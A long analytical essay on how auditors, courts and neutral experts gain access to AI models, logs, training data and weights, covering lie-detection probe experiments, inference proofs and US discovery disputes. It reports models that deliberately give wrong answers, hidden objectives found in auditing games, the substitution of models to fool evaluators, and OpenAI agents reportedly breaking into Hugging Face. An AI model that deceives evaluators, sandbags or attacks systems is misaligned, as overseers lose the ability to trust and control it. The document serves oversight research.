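Suppose an auditor has 100 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers. On average across the four models, the probe would score about 0.73. Shown one lie and one honest reply, it would pick the wrong one as the lie in 27 of every 100 pairs. The developer could improve on this in different ways:

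| What the auditor has | Score | Wrong choices per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts, no hidden layers | about 0.73 | 27 |
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 | 10 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 | 8 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 | 2 |

A developer that considers its model's internals too sensitive to share could instead offer thirty times as many transcripts, which would serve the auditor almost as well. An auditor that needs the best available answer needs both the internals and the extra transcripts.

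The swap shifts risk from the developer to its users if the transcripts come from real users. Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from a public benchmark, but in a dispute the developer might protect its own secrets by handing over 3,000 people's conversations instead of 100. More transcripts also mean more work for the auditor, who has to establish which replies are lies before training a probe on them.

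The hidden-layer access in this experiment was also modest. For each reply, the researchers averaged one layer's values and compressed them into 256 numbers. Each additional layer improved the score by 0.01 or less. An auditor who asked for "white-box access" to answer this question would be asking for far more than it needed, and the developer might refuse because it could not release its weights, even though the auditor did not need them.

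However, averages across models can mislead. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access raised the first score by 0.08 and the second by 0.21. Mistral's model was also the only one for which extra data could fully make up for missing hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of one model may therefore be wrong for another.

Probes did much worse on types of lie they had not been trained on. A probe with all the data and access scored 0.99 on the type it was trained on, but only 0.67 on average on other types. In one of these other types, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a dangerous question, and the model deliberately chose a wrong answer. Probes for two of the models did no better than guessing on that type. Extra transcripts usually made performance on new types slightly worse, and so did access to the hidden layers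 for some types, probably because the probe had learned peculiarities of its training examples. Safety evaluators worry most about deception that nobody has anticipated. On that kind of deception, these experiments give little support to a developer who says that one layer is enough or to an evaluator who says that more layers would solve the problem.

### What the curves can't settle

The classifiers in the fairness and cheating experiments each took five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 parameters, while the language models had tens of billions. The classifier results show that how much access helps depends on the question, but the figures may not hold for commercial systems.

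All the scores are lower bounds, since a more skilled auditor might do better with the same resources. A poor score from the answers alone therefore does not prove that nobody could do the audit that way, and a small gain from the internals does not prove that they contain nothing more. The gap between scores with and without the internals could grow or shrink as methods improve.

The parties to a dispute cannot draw the curves themselves, because doing so requires a set of correct answers and every level of access, including whatever the developer has refused. A decision-maker would have to use curves from research on a similar question and a similar model. Goyal and colleagues suggest that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit.

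The experiments also leave out fine-tuning and training data, which requesters often want most. The best evidence on those comes from an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in 2025. In these games, researchers give a model a hidden flaw and challenge others to find it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

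This is strong evidence that queries can miss something important. It does not show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, because the successful team had both. If a developer wants to give the next evaluator only one of them, a decision-maker can't use the game's result to choose which to order. In other research, methods for detecting deception from a model's internals only slightly outperformed methods that used its outputs.

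### Standard levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three standard access packages to give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary. They intended the packages for tests of dangerous capabilities, and considered separately access to the model, information about it and time to work.

Access Level 1 (AL1) combines black-box access with minimal information. The group suggests it for minor updates and for models that pose little risk to society at large. AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information, and suits models significantly more capable than their predecessors. AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information, and might suit a leap in capability or a release decision that depends on the result. The group believes these levels match standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without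 defining it.

Even AL1 can be more useful than a customer's account, because the developer can let the evaluator query a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, or switch off the filters around it. Without these changes, an evaluator may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

The levels are a good starting point for a negotiation, but they tie access mainly to the model's risk, and the experiments suggest that access should also depend on the question. An audit for discrimination may need only a large number of queries, even if the model is new and powerful. The levels also bundle things that an evaluator may need separately. METR's assessment of Anthropic fits none of the levels, because METR had access to many records but no unreleased models. A decision-maker would often do better to settle model access, information and time individually.

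Evaluators' time with a model before its release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and rerun any that fail. The developer has to supply staff for longer and may have to delay the release, but extra time doesn't by itself expose more of its secrets.

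### Ordinary answers leak too

Developers are right that access can leak information even when nobody hands over a file. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people extracted training data, including books, from commercial models by querying them. Others have trained new models on the answers of existing ones. This technique, known as distillation, can transfer much of a model's ability without its weights. Grey-box access adds to the risk. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who analyses the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design.

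These leaks are a weak reason to refuse an evaluator black-box access to a model that any customer can already query. They are a stronger reason when the model is unreleased or is provided without its safeguards.

Distillation also complicates the trade between access and data, because a developer that offers unlimited queries in place of the hidden layers would be offering what someone needs to copy the model. A cap on queries would limit that risk. In the experiments, a few hundred or a few thousand queries were enough for the questions tested, which suggests that an audit can still work under a cap.

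If a model reproduces long passages of a book, that is good evidence that the developer trained it on the text, and the copyright holder may not need the training data to show it. But failing to extract a passage does not show that the book was absent from the training data, so a copyright holder who cannot extract one has a better case for seeing the data.

### Rooms, interfaces, samples and secure hardware

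A requester who needs non-public material can often examine it without taking a copy, but every method of doing so leaves something the requester cannot verify.

| Method | What the requester can check | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised room | The documents and systems it sees | That the developer has left out nothing relevant |
| Interface to the developer's servers | The results of tests it designed | That the right model produced them |
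| Search or summary by the developer | The results it receives | How the developer searched or summarised |
| Sample of records without names | The records in the sample | How the developer drew the sample and what it removed |
| Secure hardware | A signed statement of which program ran | The chip's maker, and that nobody has tampered with the machine |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model gave an answer | That customers use the same model |

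The simplest way to give access without a copy is a supervised room, and the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in worked under a version of this arrangement at OpenAI's offices. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries that AI companies could copy, including escorts, background checks and temporary accounts that expire automatically. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team then has to trust colleagues whose evidence it can't see, much as the public has to trust METR. Some arbitration rules provide for a related option, sending in a neutral expert.

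Running a room takes up the developer's staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack people with experience of it. They recommend having a single employee coordinate each visit and using standard terms so that nobody has to negotiate from scratch. This is a modest burden for a company that spends billions on computing, though a small developer might struggle with several visits at once.

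Remote interfaces work well for tests of the model itself. Researchers call this structured access when the evaluator gets more than an ordinary customer does. An evaluator checking whether the model lies could send a set of questions and receive 256 numbers with each reply. Someone would still have to check that the numbers did not reveal the model's design, but that is a much smaller question than whether to release the weights.

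The developer has to build the interface and supply the computing power. The developer can also record everything the evaluator does. The record helps to detect theft, but it also shows the developer which tests to prepare for next time. The European Commission can avoid this problem in its own evaluations because it has the power to have logging switched off.

If the developer runs the tests or searches the records itself, even less leaves its control, but the requester then depends on the developer's choices, as the publishers would have done under OpenAI's offer to search its own logs. Brundage and colleagues propose having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. This could work if the auditor chose the system and its instructions, and first tested the system on documents the auditor could read in full. Otherwise the auditor would have to trust the developer's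 software instead of its staff.

A sample of logs with names removed, such as the 20 million conversations in the ChatGPT copyright case, gives the requester real records to read. The developer has to prepare the sample, and some users may still be recognisable from what they wrote. Once the developer has fixed the full list of records, the requester can supply the random numbers that select the sample, so that it has to take less on trust.

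The right sample size depends on whether the requester wants to know if something happens or how often it happens. Suppose a chatbot reproduces a newspaper article in one of every 10,000 conversations. The chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains no example is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 conversations, so a sample of that size is probably enough to find one.

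Measuring how often something happens takes far more conversations than finding out whether it ever happens. With *k* examples in the sample, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*k* of the estimate. To get within 10%, the requester needs about 384 examples, or about 3.8 million conversations if one in 10,000 contains an example. A request for millions of logs can therefore be proportionate in a dispute about how much damage something did, even though it can be excessive when the dispute is about whether it ever happened.

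A secure enclave could hide the developer's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the developer. It is a sealed-off part of a computer chip that runs a program on data the machine's owner can't read. The tests would run on the weights inside the enclave, and the chip would then sign a statement of which program ran. But the developer would normally own the machine, which gives it more opportunity to tamper than most attackers have.

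In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought that such tools probably had to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone could rely on them at scale. Enclaves also required all the parties to be online at the same time. For now, a supervised room is the safer choice for an urgent dispute.

### Proving which model answered

An evaluator who tests a model through an interface can't see what produced the answers, which is the weakness the cheating experiment exposed. A developer could send the evaluator's questions to a safer model than the one it sells, or change the answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) offers a remedy. Inference means running a model to get an answer, and Anthropic's system, FlashProve, produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave the answer.

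The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. When the model answers a prompt, the developer computes a proof that the committed model produced that answer from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the developer has used another model or prompt, it cannot in practice produce a valid proof. Because the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, cryptographers call it zero-knowledge.

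This would protect better against a substituted answer than access to hidden layers did in the experiments, and it would reveal less. Anthropic also thought customers could use the proofs to check that an intermediary had not secretly switched them to a cheaper model, and that the proofs might help verify that companies were complying with limits on the pace of AI development.

Until recently, this was too slow to be practical. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. FlashProve is much faster. Solberg (2026), who built a competing system and compares the two in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on one H100, a common data-centre chip. That figure is for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters and public weights, on passages of 1,024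 tokens. Each proof takes up about 19 megabytes.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that generating a proof still costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model. That is too much for every conversation with a popular chatbot, but an audit needs far fewer proofs. The largest lie-detection test, for example, would need 3,000 proofs if one passage of 1,024 tokens were proved for each transcript. At 111 tokens a second, a single chip could finish them in about eight hours, which a developer could hardly call an excessive burden.

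FlashProve has gaps an evaluator would need to know about. By default, a proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next word after the passage. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Models usually choose among likely words partly at random, and FlashProve does not check that choice. If a developer cut a reply short, for instance to remove a damning last paragraph, the proof would still be valid for the shorter reply.

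The proof also applies to a slightly different model from the ordinary one. The ordinary model's exact results depend on the hardware and on how many requests it handles at once, so FlashProve uses a version that computes with whole numbers. On two sets of text, the most likely next word differed between the two versions at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. A developer would have to sell the whole-number version to its customers, or convince the evaluator that the differences did not affect the test.

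Solberg's system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stopped. It costs 41 to 50 times as much as running the model, or about 6 cents for a 4,096-token request. Unlike FlashProve, it does not fully hide the weights, and someone could reconstruct them from about 20,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends it for models whose weights are already public, but disputes about access to weights rarely concern those models.

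*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a third design, for the services that companies sell. It is meant to prove individual answers without changing how a company normally runs its model, and without revealing the model's weights, hidden instructions or hidden reasoning. In tests on five models, the checks did not wrongly reject any of several million pieces of honest computation. The design would remove the need for a whole-number version of the model, and with it one of the best reasons a developer has for calling proofs impractical.

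Some companies sell proofs that outsiders can't properly assess. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* found that the launch announcement for one such system, Attestable, did not name the method of proof or include a security analysis. A requester who is offered a proof should ask for both, since without them the requester still has to take the developer's word.

Someone who already has the model can use checks that need less computation. With *TOPLOC* (2025), the company running the model stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same model can recompute those values and compare them with the fingerprint in less time than the model took to produce the original answer. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. A requester can't use it if the developer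 has refused them the weights, but it could help a neutral expert who works with the weights on the developer's premises.

Even a perfect proof of inference can't show that a model is safe, what its developer trained it on or whether a set of logs is complete. Because the commitment hides the weights, an evaluator can tell only that the same model gave every answer tested. To confirm that they get that model too, customers would need proofs tied to the same commitment, at least for a random sample of their conversations.

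## How civil courts decide what a developer must produce

An outside evaluator gets a supervised room, a sample of logs or a proof of inference only if the developer agrees. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the developer to provide them during discovery. Copyright holders in the United States have obtained training data and millions of logs from AI companies this way.

### From request to ruling

In the federal courts, a dispute over discovery usually goes through six steps:

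1. One side sends the other a written request for documents or data that bear on a claim or defence in the case.
2. The other side normally has 30 days to answer. It must give its grounds for any objection and say whether it is holding anything back.
3. The lawyers try to settle the disagreement between themselves.
4. If they fail, the requester files a motion to compel, which asks the court to order production.
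5. A magistrate judge, who handles much of the work before trial for the district judge, rules on the motion.
6. The loser has 14 days to object to the district judge, who can change the ruling only if it is "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law".

The magistrate judge's decision is often final in practice. A district judge must uphold a reasonable ruling even if they would have decided differently. An appeal to a higher court usually has to wait until the case ends, and by then the other side has read the material.

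Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". In the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein noted that whoever asks for an order has to show both first. To judge proportionality, the court considers:

- the importance of the issues at stake
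- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the information
- each side's resources
- how much the material would help to resolve the issues
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

Some of these factors favour almost anyone who sues a large AI developer, since the developer holds most of the information and can afford to produce it. The list doesn't include the interests of people outside the case, so a judge who wants to protect a chatbot's users has to count their loss of privacy as part of the burden.

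A developer can't refuse to produce material simply because it is a trade secret. The Supreme Court wrote in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that trade secrets have no absolute privilege, unlike a client's confidential talks with a lawyer. Under Rule 26(c)(1)(G), a judge can order, for good cause, that a trade secret not be revealed or that the other side see it only in a specified way. Typically, the developer first shows that the information is secret and that disclosure could do harm. The requester then shows that it needs the information for its case, and the judge weighs that need against the possible harm.

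The usual result is a protective order, which sorts material into tiers. The details vary, but many orders resemble this one:

| Label | Who may see the material | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Outside lawyers, experts, and those of the opponent's staff who need it for the case | Ordinary business documents |
| Attorneys' eyes only | Outside lawyers and approved experts | Prices, plans and technical designs |
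| Source code | The same lawyers and experts, on a computer with no internet connection and with limits on printing | Program code |

The "attorneys' eyes only" tier exists mainly for lawsuits between competitors. It lets a rival's lawyers use a document without the rival's engineers learning from it. The developer can usually also object to a particular expert seeing the document, such as one who advises another AI company. Anyone who breaks the protective order can be punished for contempt of court, which is a stronger deterrent than the contracts evaluators sign.

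Confidentiality tiers also disadvantage the requester. A newspaper's executives may have to decide whether to settle without seeing the best evidence in their own case. The company that produces a document chooses its label, and the other side has to spend time and money to challenge it, so companies tend to label too much as secret. For especially sensitive or technical material, a judge can appoint a special master or a neutral expert.

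### Keeping the logs and choosing a sample

The news publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft has tested this procedure on a large scale. The New York Times sued in December 2023. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that a dozen similar cases were brought together before Judge Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the discovery disputes.

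The publishers first had to make sure OpenAI kept the logs. ChatGPT's users can delete their conversations, and in January 2025 Wang refused a request to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether the company could instead set deleted chats aside or make them anonymous. By May, OpenAI had still not said it would do either without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete.

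Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. A few may have done so, but the order also affected many people who had deleted chats for other reasons. Wang denied a user's request to join the case and object. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

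Meanwhile, OpenAI and the publishers were negotiating over which logs the publishers would see. In May 2024 the publishers had asked for logs related to their content. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search for them because it stores old conversations in compressed form and would have to decompress billions of them first. The parties agreed to use a sample. According to OpenAI (2025), the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and the company offered up to 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million while reserving the right to ask for more. They picked the conversations from a list that did not show the contents, and OpenAI began decompressing them and removing identifying details.

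In October 2025 a disagreement over the sample emerged. The publishers wanted all of it, but OpenAI said it had agreed only to search the sample and hand over what was relevant. The publishers accused OpenAI of going back on a promise. In her *Order* of 7 November 2025, Wang decided that producing the whole sample was appropriate regardless of who was right about the agreement. She gave OpenAI until 14 November, or a week after it finished removing the identifying details. She also told both sides to keep discussing further ways to protect users.

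### Why OpenAI's privacy argument failed

OpenAI objected that removing names would not make the conversations harmless. Its software took out names, contact details and identifying numbers, but left in details such as a user's medical history, confidential source code or trading strategy. Users might also be identifiable from what remained. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them.

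OpenAI also relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), which concerned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations. A federal appeals court held that the judge should have limited disclosure to the relevant conversations. A protective order was not enough, because it could not prevent the initial disclosure to the other parties in the case.

On 5 January 2026 Stein rejected the objection. The wiretaps in *Rajaratnam* were secret and possibly illegal, but users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, he wrote, as quoted in Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*. He did not have to decide whether he would have made the same order himself. He found that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, given the safeguards already in place, the ABA Journal reports.

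This reasoning relies too much on users having shared their chats "voluntarily". They chose to share them with OpenAI, and few can have expected a newspaper's experts to read them. But the safeguards were better than the AOL comparison suggests. AOL published its users' queries on the open internet, while OpenAI had to give the logs to a limited group who could be punished for leaking them.

OpenAI's argument about consistency was stronger. Wang had denied OpenAI's request for records of the Times's own use of its models, and the company asked why a newspaper's private chats deserved more protection than those of people who had no part in the case.

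Relevance explains some of the difference. SDNY Blog reports that Wang, in an earlier ruling on the Times's use of AI, held that fair use depends on what the defendant did with the copyrighted work, and that the case "is not a referendum on the benefits of Gen AI". Stein upheld that ruling too. However, if private details that don't identify anyone are sensitive enough to count in the Times's favour, they should count equally in users' favour.

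### Why the court rejected a search by OpenAI

OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample with keywords and n-grams, which are runs of consecutive words that match an article. It would hand over the conversations it found and, for the rest, supply labels from classifiers, software that sorts conversations by type. The labels could show, for example, how many people used ChatGPT to get news. The parties had used all these methods elsewhere in the case.

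The search would have left OpenAI with very few conversations to hand over. The 99.99% figure in its first objection implied that fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant. It later updated the irrelevant share to between 99.994% and 99.999%, which leaves 200 to 1,200. OpenAI used these estimates to argue against handing over the 20 million, but it took them from the publishers, who had asked for 120 million logs because relevant conversations were so rare that they needed a large sample.

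Wang thought the rest could matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, which relies partly on the many uses of ChatGPT unrelated to the publishers' work. The publishers needed to know what those uses were to test that defence. OpenAI answered that labels would be enough and cited a part of Rule 26 that requires courts to limit discovery when a party can get the same information in a less burdensome way. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, Stein held that no authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome method or to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's.

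The publishers had good reason to distrust a search that OpenAI controlled, but the court could have had it checked without making OpenAI hand over every conversation. If the search had missed 200 relevant conversations in the sample of 20 million, a random selection of 300,000 (1.5% of the sample) would have had about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. The publishers could have inspected those 300,000 and asked for more if they found a relevant conversation that the search had missed.

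Under this compromise, the publishers could not have tried new searches without telling OpenAI what they were looking for. They had briefly raised a concern of this kind, since the law normally lets lawyers keep their preparations for a case private. That is a fair reason to want the data itself, but it is harder to say whether it outweighs the privacy of millions of people. Wang should have explained why OpenAI's proposal fell short, even if the law did not require it.

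### What the logs showed

By October 2026 both sides had studied the 20 million conversations. PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, reports in *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) that OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction. That is about one for every 830,000 conversations. OpenAI said the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates.

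The figure of 24 isn't directly comparable with the earlier estimates of 200 to 1,200, because a conversation can be relevant without repeating an article word for word. It is also too small to measure the rate precisely, since the usual margin of error on 24 examples is about 40% by the formula in the previous section.

OpenAI now uses that rarity to defend itself, which supports Wang's view that the conversations that looked irrelevant mattered. The company could have produced the same number under its own proposal, but the publishers would have had to trust it. The result also shows how many private conversations a court may expose for a small amount of direct evidence.

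The 20 million logs may also understate how often ChatGPT repeated protected works in its early days. Bloomberg Law reports that the additional 88 million logs Wang ordered in March 2026 came from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop the chatbot from repeating protected books and articles, so they could show how it behaved without one. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe these logs as "recently discovered". They add that the parties were to discuss safeguards for users in a confidential settlement conference, which users could not follow.

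In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that they also said an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier claims. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

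If the allegations are true, the parties spent months negotiating over a technical obstacle that was smaller than OpenAI had suggested. A requester rarely knows what a developer's systems can do, and a judge usually knows even less. The law partly makes up for this by letting judges impose strong penalties. If a party disobeys a discovery order, the judge can make it pay the other side's costs or treat a disputed fact as proved, which may help the requester more than the missing document would. In an extreme case, the judge can decide the whole lawsuit against the disobedient party. When electronic records have been lost, though, the harshest penalties require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of those records.

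### Training data, source code and weights

Courts and parties have used two main methods for inspecting training data. In the first, the data stays on the developer's machines. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of a group of authors examine data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. Visitors had to sign a confidentiality agreement and could not bring phones or recording devices. Lawyers have long inspected source code in software cases in much the same way.

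Experts who search on the developer's machines risk losing their work. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased results stored on one of the machines, after the newspapers' experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the company's training data. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the experts had to redo a good deal of work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the loss was deliberate, and OpenAI disputed their account.

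The second method is to give the requester a copy. *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (PayAuthors, 2026) describes an arrangement that a judge approved on 29 September in the lawsuit by Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios against the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney must copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. The studios can then analyse the data without Midjourney watching or limiting their time, but their lawyers must protect a very large collection from theft.

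Both sides agreed to the Midjourney protocol before the judge approved it. Courts can also impose disclosure. Goodwin's *The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026) reports that a court ordered OpenAI to turn over a disputed training dataset under seal, after the company argued that the data was commercially sensitive and hard to extract.

A court order doesn't guarantee that the records will turn up. Authors suing Meta over its use of torrents, a method of sharing files, wanted records of the commands people had typed on the company's computers. According to PayAuthors' *Authors say Meta has produced no server command logs from its torrenting* (2026), the plaintiffs told the court in October that it had twice ordered Meta to produce such records and that Meta had still provided none from its servers. Meta said it was still searching. The plaintiffs asked the court to make Meta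 say whether it had deleted any.

None of these orders covers the weights of a commercial model. The rules don't exempt weights, so a litigant could ask for them, but would have to explain why outputs, logs and training data were not enough. That would be hard in most copyright cases, but might be easier for someone who claims that the model itself contains a copy of their work, or that a rival built its model by stealing theirs.

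A judge who agreed that a party needed access to the weights would still have good reason to treat them more strictly than training data, because foreign intelligence services may want to steal them and a law firm's cloud account would protect them poorly. Under Rule 26(c)(1)(G), the judge could order testing on the developer's own servers instead of requiring the developer to hand over a copy.

### Who can use the courts

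Only someone with a legal claim can start this process, so an academic who merely doubts a company's safety claims can't. The claim also limits what the person suing can ask for. A copyright owner can use a lawsuit to find out whether a model repeats its articles, but not whether the model helps people make weapons.

Even litigants have trouble getting evidence from companies they haven't sued. In September 2026 a magistrate judge considered requests by people suing Meta for evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic about torrenting, licensing and the market for AI-generated writing. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026) reports that the judge refused. Refusing such requests protects companies from the cost of other people's lawsuits but makes it harder to show that a practice is common across the industry.

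Courts are slow, too. The publishers first asked for logs in May 2024, and Stein did not settle the dispute over the 20 million logs until 20 months later. The average federal civil case takes nearly three years, according to Goodwin, a law firm that recommends private arbitration to AI companies partly for that reason. Although a copyright dispute over past conduct can be settled that late, an evaluator who wants to test a model before its release needs a faster decision, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time a judge rules.

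Much of what the parties find also stays secret. The public has a qualified right to see documents that parties file for a judge to rely on, but no right to see everything they exchange in discovery. Even filed documents may be partly sealed. OpenAI's October brief, which is typical, has a redacted public version and a sealed full version. If the publishers' experts noticed something in the logs that would interest safety researchers, the protective order would normally stop them from sharing it.

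Some material eventually becomes public. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that newly public records included a message in which the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". Executives rarely volunteer such statements to outside evaluators. The message is directly relevant to fair use, which depends partly on whether a new product harms the market for the original. The parties asked Stein in September to rule on fair use without a trial, and by November he had allowed outside groups to file 56 briefs.

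### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

A state can use the same process to investigate safety if it has a law to sue under. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

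OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it will continue sharing information with Bonta's office. By early December there were no reports of a ruling on discovery.

Bonta filed the case in a state court, so Rule 26 does not apply. California's rules protect trade secret owners somewhat more. Section 1060 of the state's Evidence Code allows the owner to refuse disclosure unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. The requester has to show that the secret is both relevant and necessary to its case. Bonta alleges deception, so he could readily argue that a refusal would tend to conceal fraud.

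If the case goes ahead, the state could learn much more than the three researchers whom OpenAI allowed to investigate the attack. Its lawyers could ask for the agents' logs, follow up on what they found and question employees under oath. Users' privacy would probably matter less than in the copyright case, because the agents were taking part in a test, not talking to customers. Security would matter more, because the logs may describe how to exploit the previously unknown vulnerability that Boone reports the agents used, or others like it. A judge could keep those details from the public, or have OpenAI remove them from most copies, and still let the state see what the agents did and when the company noticed.

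## Judges and neutral experts who inspect the secret

A protective order usually lets the requester's own experts examine a developer's material. A court or arbitrator can instead have a neutral person examine it, so that the requester's side never sees it. This protects the developer's secrets better, but the requester has to trust the neutral person to find what matters.

### Who looks, who pays and what the parties learn

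The simplest method is in camera review, in which the judge reads the disputed material in private and decides whether the other side may have it. This works well for documents. For example, a judge could read the passages Anthropic removed from METR's report and compare them with the company's reasons for removing them. But a judge could not tell from a file of weights whether a model has a dangerous ability.

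Judges don't always agree to inspect secret material. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court held that before a judge reads a client's confidential communications with a lawyer to look for evidence of crime or fraud, the party requesting the review must give a factual basis for believing that it may reveal such evidence.

For longer or more technical work, a judge can appoint a special master under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure if the parties consent, or if no available judge could handle a pretrial or post-trial matter effectively and in time. The parties can comment on the appointment first, and the judge must consider whether it is fair to make them pay for it. The judge's order must state when the master may talk to one side alone, which is important in a dispute over secrets because the developer may be unable to explain its material with the requester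 listening.

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert, either one the parties agree on or one the judge chooses. The expert must report any findings to both sides. Either side can question the expert under oath, and both can still call their own experts.

A neutral expert can also inspect a developer's systems in private arbitration, under rules for AI disputes published by JAMS (2024), an American company that supplies arbitrators.

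| | Who appoints the neutral | Who pays | What the neutral sees | What the parties receive | How they can challenge a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In camera review | Nobody; the judge does the reading | The public, through the court's budget | The disputed items | A ruling, sometimes with redacted copies | Objection or appeal; the higher court can read the sealed items |
| Special master (Rule 53) | The judge | The parties, in shares the judge sets | Whatever the appointing order covers | An order or a report with recommendations | Objection, normally within 21 days; the judge usually decides the facts and law afresh |
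| Court-appointed expert (Rule 706) | The judge | The parties in most civil cases; public funds in criminal cases | Whatever the judge's instructions cover | The expert's findings | Cross-examination and rival experts |
| Neutral expert under the JAMS rules | The arbitrator, if both sides ask | The parties equally, unless the arbitrator shifts the cost | AI systems and related material in a secured environment | A written report and testimony at the hearing | Argument before the arbitrator; courts rarely overturn the award |

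### The breath-test machine

The New Jersey Supreme Court tried to have a neutral firm inspect a company's software, but the parties could not agree on one. The software ran the Alcotest, a machine made by Draeger Safety Diagnostics that police use to estimate a driver's blood alcohol from their breath. Twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged its results. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the court describes appointing a retired appeal judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to hold hearings on whether the machine was reliable.

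The defendants wanted the source code, the instructions that Draeger's programmers had written. King proposed a standard protective order and invited Draeger to join the case. The company declined to join and refused to disclose the code under any circumstances. King concluded that he could hold the refusal against the machine, but he went ahead without the code. He had to rely on tests that checked the machine's readings of samples of known strength. After four months of hearings, he reported in February 2007 that the machine was generally reliable but needed some changes.

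Draeger then joined the case, and the court sent it back to King so that the defendants could have the code analysed. To protect Draeger's secrets, the court wanted a single independent software firm that both sides accepted. The sides failed to agree on one, which left the choice to King, but he told the court he was not well equipped to make it. The court then let each side hire a firm at its own expense. The two firms reached different conclusions, and King heard ten more days of testimony before deciding between them.

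The inspection found a software error. The Alcotest takes a third breath sample when the first two readings are too far apart. In those cases, a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, could make the final result wrong. The printout still listed each measurement correctly, so a formula could recover the right result. The court ordered the state to recalculate the result in every pending case with three samples, and required a correction to the software.

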